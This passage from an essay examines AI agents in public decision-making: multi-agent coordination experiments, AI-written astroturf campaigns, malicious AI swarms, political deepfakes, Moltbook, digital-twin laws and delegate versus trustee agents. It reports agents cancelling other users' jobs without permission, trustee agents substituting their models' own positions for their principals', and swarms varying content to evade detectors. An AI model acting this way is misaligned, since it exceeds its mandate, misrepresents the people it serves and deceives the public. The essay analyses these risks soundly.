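That result may not mean that everyone would gain if everyone had an agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) found problems when the agents had to share something. It compared groups in which each user had a separate agent, which could message the others, with groups in which one agent served all the users. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

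| Task | One shared agent | Separate agents | What helped separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing a computing budget among researchers | 64% | 30% | A lead agent told to rank jobs by value |
| Adding code to a project before a deadline | 92% | 81% | A known order of priority |
| Fitting urgent patients into a full clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | Firmer instructions to book them that day |

In a fourth task, agents arranged a group meal or trip, and one user had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. The shared agent met the request about twice as often as the separate agents did. The separate agents usually passed the request on, but the agent placing the order often hadn't read the message before ordering. When the researchers simply reran failed attempts, Opus 5 met the request 46 per cent of the time. This rose to 73 per cent when they blocked the order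 until that agent had read its messages.

As groups sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of GPT-5.6-sol agents that did anything fell from 82 to 25 per cent. Some models also cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission, and the runs in which this happened usually scored higher. A good group result could therefore hide that one user's agent had stopped another user's work.

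Paliskara and colleagues also show that separate clinic agents, given the firmer instructions, succeeded 95 per cent of the time, more often than the shared agent. But somebody has to set those instructions, and when agents from different households or companies meet, there may be nobody with the authority to do so.

Agents can interfere with one another even when they share no calendar or budget. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes a route-choice experiment in which agents that received the same warning responded in the same way and did worse as a group than people did. Of the 240 human participants, 129 had an average travel time of less than an hour, but no agent did.

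### What carries over to public decisions

These experiments are most relevant to public decisions that people negotiate. If the council closed the main street on Saturdays and let shopkeepers' agents divide up the remaining delivery times, it would need a rule for urgent deliveries and a check that agents had read one another's requests. It should probably also offer every shopkeeper the same model, since those with a weaker one might lose the best times without knowing it. However, agents that run on the same model are more likely to make the same mistakes. A yes-or-no vote on the closure needs no such coordination, because the agents only submit ballots to be counted by a fixed rule.

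The results don't show that one shared agent should make public decisions. In most of the tasks, Paliskara and colleagues could calculate the best outcome because they had decided what each job was worth or what counted as success. Residents disagree about such judgments, so whoever told a shared agent how to weigh a quiet street against a shop's takings would be making the political decision. The users in the experiments also could not exaggerate their needs, as a shopkeeper might if urgent deliveries got the best times.

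A successful trial with shareholders would also leave questions open. Fulay and colleagues call company voting a test bed for AI representation more generally, and a trial could show whether agents predict people's votes and whether people bother to correct them. But funds weight votes by money, so Ana's $40,000 counts for more than Ben's $30,000. In a fund with a few large savers and many small ones, agents could be accurate per dollar and still misrepresent most of the people. The fund would have to publish accuracy per person as well before a council could learn much from the trial.

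## Simulated people nobody authorised

Some AI simulations act for a person who agreed to it, such as an executive's AI double or an agent that haggles over someone's old bicycle. Others enter public life without permission from anyone they appear to speak for. Some of these pose as citizens who don't exist, and some copy a real person, living or dead. On Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, it is often unclear whether a human is behind a post.

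### Letters from invented constituents

Suppose the council invites comments on the Saturday street closure and receives 200 emails, 120 of them in favour. If an opponent has a language model write 50 objections from invented residents, apparent support falls from 60 per cent to 48. Fifty fakes are enough because few real people write in. Officials could once recognise such a campaign by its identical form letters, but a model can give every invented resident a different tone and reason for writing.

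In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether American state legislators would take such letters seriously. They trained GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on advocacy letters and had it write hundreds more, some left-wing and some right-wing. According to The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*, they sent more than 7,000 legislators 32,000 emails about guns, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. Undergraduates wrote half of the emails and GPT-3 wrote the rest.

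The researchers then compared how often legislators replied, assuming that a busy office would ignore a message that was robotic or made no sense. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* reports that response rates for the two sets of emails were nearly identical on gun control and health policy. On education, GPT-3's emails got more replies, though the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that legislators found the machine's emails almost as credible as the students'.

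A reply is a weak measure of influence, since an assistant can send one without the legislator changing a vote. The students' emails, like GPT-3's, came from made-up constituents, so the experiment shows that people could already fool legislators with invented letters and that a language model could do it nearly as well with much less work. Models have improved a lot since GPT-3, so legislators would probably find it no easier now to tell their emails from a person's.

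### Twenty thousand emails to an air regulator

A regulator in Southern California received something similar in 2025, though nobody has fully established what it was. The South Coast Air Quality Management District had spent nearly two years on rules that it estimated would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. The rules would have added fees starting at $100 for new gas furnaces and $50 for new gas water heaters. The district's board rejected them in June by 7 votes to 5.

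Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, although an agenda item normally attracts only a handful of comments. A *Los Angeles Times* investigation, republished as GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, which advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. The district's cybersecurity team contacted a small sample of the senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it.

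Five replies can't show how many of the emails were fake. Even if the five had been a random sample, the true share of senders who knew nothing about their message could have been anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. People who were surprised to hear from the district may also have been more likely to answer.

The influence of the emails is just as uncertain. Agency insiders said the emails had almost certainly affected the decision, but the board had other reasons to hesitate. A federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and many of the roughly 250 people who joined the board meeting opposed the rules over the cost. The vote was close enough that even a small effect from the emails could have changed the result, but nobody measured their effect.

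It is also unclear what CiviClick used AI for. Matt Klink, the consultant who took credit for the campaign, says it informed residents about the rules and made it easy for them to contact the board. CiviClick's chief executive says it contacted more than half a million people. If every sender read and approved a letter, the campaign was ordinary lobbying, even if AI wrote the text. If CiviClick sent letters in the names of people who didn't know about the letters, that was impersonation, with or without AI. Such letters are harder to catch than letters from invented residents, because the name and address belong to a real person.

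The Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that state lawmakers asked for an investigation in March 2026. ("Astroturf" means fake grassroots support.) The Sierra Club had supported the rules. One of its officials told the *Los Angeles Times* that a campaign in North Carolina had used CiviClick emails to back a gas pipeline.

### Feigned majorities

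Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of operations that could stay in a community for years, whereas a letter campaign ends with the vote. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that has persistent identities and memories and pursues shared goals while varying its tone and content. Their definition also requires that the swarm adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight and be able to work across platforms.

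In the town, a swarm might start with forty accounts spread across Facebook groups for shopkeepers, parents and cyclists. For months they discuss football and the weather. When the council proposes the closure, the shopkeepers' accounts mention takings, the parents' accounts mention the drive to practice, and a few of the cyclists' accounts reluctantly agree with them. A resident who belongs to all three groups would think that people with different interests had reached the same conclusion independently, when one operator was running all the accounts. This variety would also help the swarm evade older detection software, which looks for accounts that behave too much alike.

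Schroeder and colleagues separate what researchers have observed from what they expect. Language models have changed people's firmly held beliefs in laboratory experiments. Deepfakes (AI-made images, audio or video that imitate something real) appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently to get the articles into AI training data. None of these observations measures the effect of a swarm on an election.

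The closest measurement is of an operation run by people. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency used fake Twitter accounts to try to influence American politics, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could overcome the cost and slowness of human operators. They also note that the agency wanted to spread distrust, which measures of opinions and turnout would miss. But posting more would achieve little if the same 1 per cent saw it. A swarm would have to get into communities that the Russian accounts never reached, and the claim that it would is still a forecast.

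Their proposed defences include constant monitoring for suspicious coordination, with public audits, and optional filters that label or hide posts likely to come from a swarm. They also suggest testing detectors on simulated social networks. But real grassroots campaigns also appear suddenly and repeat the same points. A regulator that learned to ignore floods of email would also ignore some real residents, and opponents could dismiss any inconvenient group as bots.

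Fake accounts can invent politicians as well as citizens. *Fake parliament clips stir up concern over contentious policies* (Summers, September 2026) describes dozens of AI-generated Facebook videos in which nonexistent Australian MPs ask provocative questions. In one, a woman asks whether the country should cancel driving licences after the age of 60. She stands at the green benches of the House of Representatives, but the man beside her sits on a red Senate bench, and the desk bears the word "AUSTLIM". Some viewers still believed the clip, and one guessed that the proposal came from a young politician who didn't drive. Summers found none of the questions in the official parliamentary record. The videos misled people about what their parliament was debating, but they didn't copy a real person who could complain.

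### Copies of the living and the dead

An imitation of a real politician comes with a reputation that an invented politician lacks. Shortly before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, voters received automated calls in a cloned version of President Joe Biden's voice. Biden could at least deny making the calls, but a dead politician can't disown an imitation, and parties in two countries took advantage of this at about the same time.

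A few weeks before Indonesia's February 2024 election, a party released an AI-generated video of former president Suharto, who died in 2008. According to VentureBeat, the simulated Suharto urged people to vote for a former general from his military-backed regime, who went on to win. In India, a simulated M. Karunanidhi, a film writer and politician who died in 2018, appeared on a large screen before a live audience and praised the leadership of his son M. K. Stalin, a serving state leader. It was Karunanidhi's third such appearance in six months.

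VentureBeat treats the Suharto video as having influenced voters, but its evidence is the video's 5 million views. Some viewers will have watched out of curiosity, and others already supported the general, so the view count doesn't show how many votes changed.

These cases differ from the Biden calls because they don't need to deceive anyone. The people watching Karunanidhi presumably knew that he was dead, so a label saying "made with AI" would have told them little. The simulation used his standing to support an opinion about current politics that he never gave. A campaign that replayed an old recording of him praising his son would also have drawn on viewers' affection for him, but they could have checked what he said and when. The new speech can't be checked against anything, and even the best simulation is only a guess about what he would have thought years after his death.

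Museums use the same technology with much less controversy. At the Musée d'Orsay in Paris, visitors could question a simulated Vincent van Gogh based on more than 800 of his letters. A rule requiring consent for every simulation of a dead person would prevent this, since van Gogh cannot give it.

### Who can consent for the dead

*Generative ghosts* are AI systems that represent people after their deaths, and start-ups already offer them. In *Generative Ghosts* (2024), Morris and Brubaker note that simple memorial chatbots have existed for years, but that powerful models are changing what such systems can do and how many people make them. They call for policies to protect privacy, consent and safety, and acknowledge that the social effects are hard to foresee.

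The clearest permission is one the person gave before dying. A politician could leave instructions allowing a simulation to explain her record in a museum but not to endorse candidates. But she can't change those instructions after she dies. If she had allowed the simulation to endorse her party's candidates and the party later dropped everything she stood for, nobody could ask her whether she still agreed.

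If the person left no instructions, the family is the obvious alternative, and some laws give it that role. But relatives may have interests of their own. Stalin is Karunanidhi's son, but he was also the person being praised, so his approval would be weak evidence that his father would have agreed. Inheriting the right to license someone's face also doesn't make a relative an authority on that person's politics, and relatives may disagree with each other.

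A stricter rule for campaigns would avoid most of these problems. Parties could quote or replay what a dead person really said, but could not produce a new endorsement unless the person had specifically allowed it. This would have ruled out the Suharto video and the Karunanidhi speech, unless the man depicted had allowed it, and would not affect the museum. The rule would need an exception for satire, where nobody takes the words as the dead person's own.

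### A public made of agents

Moltbook looks like Reddit, but humans are not supposed to post there. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within three days of the site's opening in January 2026. They debated whether they were conscious, founded a religion about crustaceans called Crustafarianism and published manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

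The agents on the site were much less independent than they looked. The site claimed to have 1.5 million of them, but the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human accounts behind them, or about 88 agents per person. 404 Media found that a security hole also let humans post as any agent.

Li tried to separate automatic posts from prompted ones by their timing. Moltbook's agents typically run on software with a heartbeat of four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals, while one that a human keeps prompting should not. For each agent, Li calculated

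coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap.

An agent with gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours has an average gap of 4 hours and a standard deviation of about 0.8, which gives a coefficient of 0.2. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but a standard deviation of 6, which gives a coefficient of 1.5. Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Among the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were autonomous by this measure, 54.8 per cent were human-influenced, and 29.9 per cent fell in between.

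These figures are rough because an agent may wake on schedule and find nothing worth posting. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts at random a quarter of the time will have a coefficient of about 0.87 without any human involvement, so the middle group may contain many autonomous agents. Li relies mainly on a 44-hour shutdown of the site to confirm the method, but gives conflicting accounts of what happened afterwards. In one, human-influenced agents returned first because their owners logged them back in. In the other, agents with automatic schedules returned before the humans did.

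The evidence about the most famous posts is better. Li traced six topics that had spread widely, including consciousness, Crustafarianism and hostility to humans, and none began with an agent that posted at clearly regular intervals. Agents wrote about "my human" because the site's instructions suggested sharing something they had helped their human with. Four accounts produced about a third of all comments in the first part of the study, nearly all on a single day. When two of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart.

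*When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write files setting out an agent's beliefs, personality, topics and posting rules, though some owners leave more open than others. The paper compares the result to a "programmable persona". An agent that follows such a file may post at regular intervals, without anyone approving each post, and still only be repeating what its owner told it to believe.

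Some of the agents' behaviour came from neither their owners nor the site. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they posted more after receiving many upvotes, moved away from their assigned personas and objected when others broke a community's norms. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that when the site's instructions changed, the amount of posting and spam quickly changed too, but the uniform vocabulary and flattering tone stayed the same, which suggests that these came from the underlying models. Agents hardly ever argued, and their votes were a poor guide to the quality of a post.

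Statistics for the whole site look more human. Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, examined about 185,000 active agents and found that activity was concentrated in a small minority and interest in posts faded over time, much as in human communities. These patterns can arise whenever many participants compete for limited attention, so they are poor evidence that the agents formed a public with views of its own.

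Moltbook is not known to have affected any public decision. The risk is that someone will treat a site like it as a measure of public opinion. If the council opened an online consultation to agents and counted each one as a participant, 17,000 people could be counted as 1.5 million, and the owners with the most agents would have the most influence.

### When speaking for others lets people in

Banning every simulated voice that lacks a mandate would be a mistake. Political theorists use "ventriloquism" to mean speech that appears to come from the people but comes from someone else, and the practice has a long history outside computing. The American Declaration of Independence was written in the name of a people who had never met to approve its wording, and it gained its authority partly because enough of them accepted it afterwards.

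On this view, the people never speak all at once, so someone always has to speak in their name. There is good reason to restrict this practice where it mainly fools the gullible. But it can also bring an ignored group into politics, and listeners are partly responsible for what they choose to believe. A policy that only silences suspicious voices may protect the people officials already listen to.

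Suppose a charity interviews hostel tenants who never write to the council because they work nights or don't speak English well. It uses a language model to write a statement in the voice of a typical tenant. None of the tenants authorised the text, but councillors may learn something true from it that they would not have learned from emails. If the charity says how it wrote the statement and shows it to the tenants, the tenants can object. If it sends the same material as letters from 50 invented tenants, councillors will be wrong about how many people have spoken, and the real tenants may never learn that anyone spoke for them.

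The argument is weakest when the audience that accepts a voice has nothing at stake. Shoppers from another town might find the invented tenants convincing, but they can't replace the approval of the people in the hostel. Schroeder and colleagues similarly accept that personal AI tools could help people who lack time or fluency take part in politics, provided users disclose the tools and don't impersonate anyone.

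### What the laws reach

California responded to the flood of emails with Senate Bill 1159, which became law on 30 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). It excludes AI systems from the meaning of "person" in several laws, including those on public records and open meetings. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version, lists autonomous agents and robots among the exclusions. An agent therefore can't claim the public's right to comment.

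The law is less useful against the emails that prompted it. Senator Christopher Cabaldon's office, which brought the bill, complained of fake messages sent in real residents' names. Such a message appears to come from a person, so an agency still has to find out whether that person sent it. Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition opposed the bill because they thought it would make it harder to take part without doing much about fraud. An analysis for the California Assembly proposed an amendment to protect people who use AI to help them participate, which would partly address that objection.

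Laws on digital replicas instead cover copies of real people. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California legislation end of session check in* reports that another new California law, SB 1111, extends the state's right of publicity to highly realistic computer-generated copies of a voice or likeness. SB 1111 also brings some uses of these copies under the law against false impersonation. A person whose face appears in a fake endorsement could use such a law, but there would be no one to bring a case over the fake Australian MPs.

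In Britain, Chi Onwurah MP (2026), who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, proposed a broader law against what she calls "stealth-twinning". Her main concern is technology companies that build models of people from their purchases, friends and viewing habits, then use those models to predict behaviour and target advertising. She introduced the bill on 9 September 2026 under the ten minute rule, which gives a backbench MP a short slot to propose legislation.

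In *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, Onwurah provisionally defines a digital twin as a digital replica or representation of an individual that simulates human appearance or cognitive performance. It must also have characteristics such as speech, knowledge, personality, values or preferences. Under the bill, creating a digital twin would require the person's explicit consent, in the sense British data protection law already uses for sensitive information. Children under 13 could not consent. The bill would allow exemptions, and Onwurah gives educational research and dead people as examples.

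UK Parliament's *Personal Data (Digital Twins) Bill* (2026) would cover far more than deepfakes. It describes its subject as software that uses personal data to model someone's preferences or behaviour, which could include an ordinary film recommendation system. A company that simulated identifiable voters from their card purchases would probably need their permission, but a campaign that invented voters would not need anyone's, because the simulations would not represent real individuals. If the exemption for the dead stayed in the bill, they would have the least protection even though they are the least able to object to being simulated.

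Howse (2026), in *Tech giants need ban on creating AI-powered 'digital twins,' UK lawmaker says*, considered the bill unlikely to pass without government support. In September, the UK Parliament listed the bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, for 13 November.

Onwurah points to stronger protection elsewhere. By her account, Tennessee's ELVIS Act treats a person's name, voice and likeness as property that passes to heirs, Denmark gives people rights over their own face, voice and body, and France makes it a crime to publish certain deepfakes without consent. Tennessee's approach most clearly covers the dead, though whoever inherited or bought the rights would decide whether to allow a posthumous endorsement.

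Disclosure laws instead let people use a simulation as long as they admit it. California's 2019 Bot Act requires people who use automated accounts to try to influence others about politics or sales to disclose that the accounts are automated. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Professional users of AI must disclose deepfakes they make with it, with lighter rules for art and satire. They must also label AI-written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This last duty probably wouldn't cover emails to a regulator, since they aren't published to inform the public.

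| Law or bill | Invented citizens | Copies of real people | Agents that post to one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1159 | Yes, but fakes under human names are hard to catch | Only in dealings with public bodies | Only if they approach a public body |
| California SB 1111 | No | Yes | Only if they copy a real person |
| UK digital twins bill | No | Yes, but perhaps not the dead | Only if they model a real person |
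| California Bot Act | Yes, for automated accounts that hide what they are | Yes, for such accounts | Little, unless they try to influence people |
| EU AI Act | In part | Yes, by requiring labels | Little, unless they deal with people |

Even under these laws, the air district would not have known which of its 20,000 emails were real. Asking the senders was the right idea, but the district needed far more answers. If 200 randomly chosen senders had replied and 60 per cent had denied writing, the share among all senders would probably have been between 53 and 67 per cent. The board would have had a useful figure before it voted, and no resident would have had to prove their identity to comment.

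## Can a simulation represent anyone?

Fake constituents and cloned politicians speak for people who never gave permission. Suppose instead that a resident chooses an AI agent, tells it a lot about herself and lets it vote for her on a Saturday street closure. Supporters and critics of such agents disagree about whether it would represent her, even if it voted as she would have.

### The case for a personal agent

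The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an extract from their book *Rewiring Democracy*, that representatives learn very little from elections about what people want. Representative democracy exists because people can't all take part in every decision. But a voter who picks one of four candidates conveys no more than the answers to two yes-or-no questions, and does so only every few years, so the winner has to guess the rest. Referendums ask about a single policy but usually allow only a yes or a no, so a popular idea can fail because of its wording, and its supporters may wait years to try again.

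Voting more often would let people express more of their views, but most people don't have time to study hundreds of proposals. A personal agent could learn its user's views and vote on the user's behalf, asking when those views were unclear. Schneier and Sanders imagine a legislature of millions of such agents debating and voting on bills. They also think agents could make politics fairer. Poorer people vote less often, and a minority spread thinly across many districts may never elect anyone. Equal access to agents would reduce both problems. Agents could even speak for children and future generations, although people who haven't been born couldn't confirm that an agent represented them correctly.

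In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) would have every citizen's agent vote on every legislative proposal, and sees this as a return to direct democracy. Gudiño-Rosero places augmented democracy between representative and direct democracy, because agents would let citizens take part more often and in more detail.

None of this requires an AI politician. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo separate the two ideas in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, where each citizen controls their own agent. If a single AI politician misjudged the street closure, everyone would have to live with the mistake, but a resident with her own agent could correct or replace that agent without persuading anyone else. This difference shrinks if all the agents run on the same model.

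### Is a good likeness enough?

An agent that gives the same answers as a resident resembles her in one important respect, and descriptive representation is based on this kind of resemblance. But a spreadsheet of survey answers matches the respondents exactly, and it doesn't make them present at a meeting. To stand in for the resident, the agent would also have to respond as she would when someone amended the proposal or raised a point she had never considered.

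People are poor judges of whether their agents can represent them, according to Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*. Twelve people in the UK helped build agents to represent them on household energy. Each corrected a description that a model had written from their survey answers, then compared the agent's responses to three scenarios with their own. If the responses differed too much, the software revised the description and tried again. Ten of the 12 later strongly agreed that their agent did a good job of representing their preferences.

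Fell also gave a new set of scenarios to the people and, separately, to their agents. Some agents took the same side as the person they represented throughout, while others almost always took the opposite side. People sometimes chose neither side, but agents never did. One scenario proposed slowing down electric car charging when little renewable power was available. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides on this proposal, the agent was in favour and the person was against. No participant could have noticed this pattern, because each saw only one agent.

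An agent could vote differently from its principal even when their reasons were similar. One participant opposed a proposal on energy tariffs because a sick child might not be able to keep warm. The agent supported the proposal but called for "strong transparency and safeguards", and it did not mention the child.

Twelve people are too few to show how common such mismatches are, and most participants had no settled views on the subject and might themselves have answered differently on another day. Still, the study is a good reason not to treat a user's satisfaction as proof that a simulation is faithful. Even a faithful simulation wouldn't qualify as someone's representative on that basis alone, just as a neighbour who shares all of the resident's political views has no right to cast her ballot.

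### Permission for what nobody can foresee

The resident can give an agent that right, at least where the law allows it, but she can't know what it will say. The mandate can still be valid, because people who elect a member of parliament or give a relative power of attorney can't foresee every decision either. They need a fair idea of whom they are trusting and with what, and a way to end the arrangement. But they will usually have tested an agent for only an hour or so, while they may have known the relative for decades.

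Fell calls the design process an "overtrust engine". Participants tested their agents on only a few questions, and the software revised most of the bad answers. People also tend to find general descriptions of themselves uniquely accurate, as they do with horoscopes, and to think well of things they helped to make. The participants' approval was reasonable evidence about the questions they had tested, but very weak evidence about electric cars, which the interviews had not covered. A mandate would be better founded if it covered only subjects on which someone had compared the agent's answers with new ones from the person it represents.

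Low and Duys object that once developers have built a digital twin, whether from personal data or a one-off survey, people get no further say over how it represents them. That would be a good reason to reject a permanent mandate, but it is a weaker objection to Hidalgo's original proposal, which let owners correct their twins and switch algorithms at any time.

A person's later approval can't always make up for an agent's weak mandate. One of Fell's participants liked the idea of making cheap energy tariffs for poorer households depend on the time of day, because this might discourage people from watching television all day. The agent pointed out that some households would find it hard to change when they used power. The participant then said the agent had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want". The agent may have expressed what the participant already believed, or the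 participant may have adopted a view that sounded kinder. In the second case, the approval is evidence of the agent's influence.

### On whose judgement?

A representative who follows instructions exactly can still fail the person who gave them. Suppose the resident tells her agent to support the closure, but the final proposal also removes the bus stop she depends on. A Yes vote would follow her instruction and leave her worse off. Edmund Burke argued in 1774 that representatives should have much wider discretion. He told the voters of Bristol that a representative owed them his judgement and would betray them if he sacrificed it to their opinion.

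Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested what happens when a language model uses this kind of discretion. They had GPT-4o invent 100 varied Americans, and four models then voted for each of them in two ways. As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well each option would serve the person. In one version of the trustee test, the model gave separate scores for the short and long term, and the researchers combined them as

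*U* = *α* × short-term score + (1 − *α*) × long-term score.

Each agent voted for the option with the higher *U*. Suppose an agent represents a shopkeeper in a vote on closing a street, using scores and a value of *α* that the shopkeeper did not supply. The model gives closing the street 30 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and keeping it open 60 and 50. With *α* at 0.8, closing the street scores 38 and keeping it open scores 58, so the agent votes No. With *α* at 0.2, the scores are 62 and 52, so it votes Yes.

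On contested questions, when the models voted as trustees and put most weight on the long term, their votes moved towards their defaults, the positions they took with no voter to represent. GPT-4o's votes matched its default 63 per cent of the time as a delegate and 83 per cent as a trustee. For the other three models, agreement rose by 11 to 15 percentage points. Average support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 per cent. Votes cast for Republican and low-income profiles shifted most.

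On questions where experts largely agree, such as limiting carbon emissions, the trustee votes moved towards the experts' view. This is weak evidence in favour of trustees, because every model's default already matched the experts on those questions and the votes may have drifted towards that default. Because the voters were invented, none of them could say whether the trustee had served them well.

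Human trustees are biased too, but the members of a parliament have different biases, while agents built on one model may all share the same bias. The models in the study are now old, and newer ones may drift less. Even so, an agent should probably depart from an instruction only to serve an aim its principal has stated, and should tell her first. Under this rule, it could depart from her instruction over the bus stop if she had mentioned relying on it, but it could not support more immigration based on a model's prediction that she would benefit in thirty years.

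### The objection from participation

Some critics would still object if agents became highly accurate. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, set accuracy aside and argue that democracy has other purposes, including the chance to take part and to change one's mind through contact with opponents. The objection can be set out in three steps:

1. A democratic decision is legitimate partly because people form their views with others.
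2. When an agent predicts an absent person's view, that person has not formed it with others.
3. A correct prediction is therefore not participation, and a decision built from such predictions lacks part of its legitimacy.

Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* defends the first step by separating two purposes of civic life, collecting people's preferences and forming citizens. In ancient Athens, the Assembly met about 40 times a year, and most male citizens spent a year on the council that set its agenda. Professional administrators would have been quicker, but citizens learned to govern by doing it. The French writer Alexis de Tocqueville similarly defended juries because they taught people to take responsibility, though he thought they were slower than judges and more likely to make legal errors. Athens is an awkward model, however, because its Assembly once voted to kill all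 the men of the city of Mytilene and enslave the women and children, and only about a tenth of the people under Athenian rule had political rights.

A modern dispute supports the first step better. When the United States reconsidered the algorithm that allocates kidneys to transplant patients, doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but then had to share it with patients and donors' families. Agreement took a decade, and people's ideas of what was fair changed along the way. Not everyone was happy with the result, but most participants could accept it. Agents that had recorded everyone's opinion in the first year might have been perfectly accurate and still missed the eventual compromise.

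In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), the political scientist David Altman argues that referendums started by citizens can release political pressure before it turns into unrest, but only where there is informed debate, a strong civil society and trust in institutions. He worries most about AI-run campaigning, but he also warns of a "permanent plebiscite", in which leaders keep putting questions to the public without time for argument. Agents that can vote within seconds would make this much easier. Altman wants a compulsory delay before votes on citizens' initiatives. With delegate agents, a delay would help only if people used it to talk to one another and then updated their agents.

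The second step is weaker. If the resident has argued about traffic with her neighbours for years, her agent reports an opinion she formed with others. The step holds best for new questions, on which she has no opinion yet. Lazar and Manuali accept that a process with several rounds could let people update their views. They consider the lack of contact with opponents a deeper problem, because seeing an issue from someone else's side has value in itself and makes compromise easier.

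The objection is a strong argument against replacing public debate with predictions, but it doesn't show that an agent can't represent someone in a town where people still argue about the street. A member of parliament can represent voters who take no part in parliament's debates.

### Absent citizens and absent principals

Supporters reply that most people don't deliberate now. In a survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, 48.7 per cent said that one of the main things keeping them from having a say in community decisions was that their view would not change anything. If a resident never goes to meetings, an agent doesn't replace any discussion she would have had, and it gives her a vote she wouldn't otherwise have cast. But her neighbour, who does go, might stop once he has an agent too. Schneier and Sanders, who share this worry, think people develop political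 preferences through education, discussion and debate, and could lose the ability to do so if they left the arguing to agents. The experiments so far have been too short to measure this.

Another reply is that human representatives also act while the people they represent are absent. This is true, but a councillor hears opponents, bargains with them and can come home with a different opinion, which voters can then question. When agents only submit predicted votes, nobody deliberates. Agents that debate, as they do on Habermolt, partly address this. Their arguments may improve a joint statement, but they can't change a citizen's mind unless the citizen reads them.

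Agents could also prompt people to think. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that AI could notify people when lawmakers take up an issue that particularly matters to them, and that even this partial help would benefit democracy. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 77.2 per cent of respondents said they would be more likely to get involved if they received a personal AI report on how a community decision would affect their household.

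Cosmos Institute doubts that any AI system can shape people into citizens, but accepts that one could make it easier to take part, for instance by rewriting a planning document in plain language. This is the most convincing of the replies, but it only supports using AI as a decision aid. A delegate agent would have to both vote on routine matters and alert the person it represents to the rest.

### A perfect predictor

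Suppose a resident called Maya has an agent that always correctly predicts how she would vote. It votes Yes on the street closure without her ever knowing. The count is the same as if she had voted herself. The vote also depends on her opinion, because the agent would have voted No if she had opposed the closure.

Maya has still lost something. She doesn't know that she has voted, so she can't explain her vote to the shopkeeper next door or take responsibility for it. She has also missed a chance to think about the question.

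This makes it unclear what a perfect prediction would be. If Maya would have stayed at home, the correct prediction is no vote, and agents like hers would do nothing for turnout. To be useful, the agent has to predict what she would have chosen if she had voted. But having to vote might have led her to read the plans or talk to a neighbour who uses a walking frame. More accurate software can't settle whether Maya's real vote is the one based on her first impression or the one based on thinking she never did.

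If Maya can look up how the agent voted, she can defend the vote or complain about it, and can change her instructions for next time, but she can't change this result. An employer or relative could also demand to see the record, which is partly what secret ballots exist to prevent.

If the agent instead tells her the day before and lets her veto the vote, she regains most of what she lost. She would never need to veto a perfect agent's vote, but letting it stand would now be her own decision, provided she saw the message. People seem to want this kind of control. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 American adults about AI agents in everyday life and work, found that they often favoured letting AI do much of a task while a human kept oversight or the final say. Fell's participants all initially preferred an agent that advised them and acted only with explicit permission.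 With real agents, though, a veto is of little use if people ignore the messages, and few Habermolt users ever corrected their agents.

Suppose, finally, that Maya changed her mind yesterday after talking to her neighbour. An agent that relies on last month's interview will vote according to her old view. People who vote by post run the same risk, but they choose when to send their ballots. To keep up with Maya, the agent would have to monitor her more or less constantly, including her conversations, and she might reasonably prefer a less accurate agent.

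If only Maya has a perfect agent, the town loses very little, because everyone else is still arguing about the closure. If every resident has one, nobody needs to campaign or hold a meeting. The agents would then have to predict what people would have thought after a public debate that never took place.

### Would the losers accept the result?

Symbolic representation depends on whether people accept someone as standing for them. A demanding test is whether people who lose a vote still accept the outcome, which political scientists call losers' consent. Lazar and Manuali doubt that losers would accept the outcome if AI were involved, because anyone can understand a majority vote but nobody can fully inspect a language model's reasoning. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) similarly argues that voters decide for themselves how to turn their preferences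 into a vote, whereas an AI system does this for them in ways they can hardly interpret.

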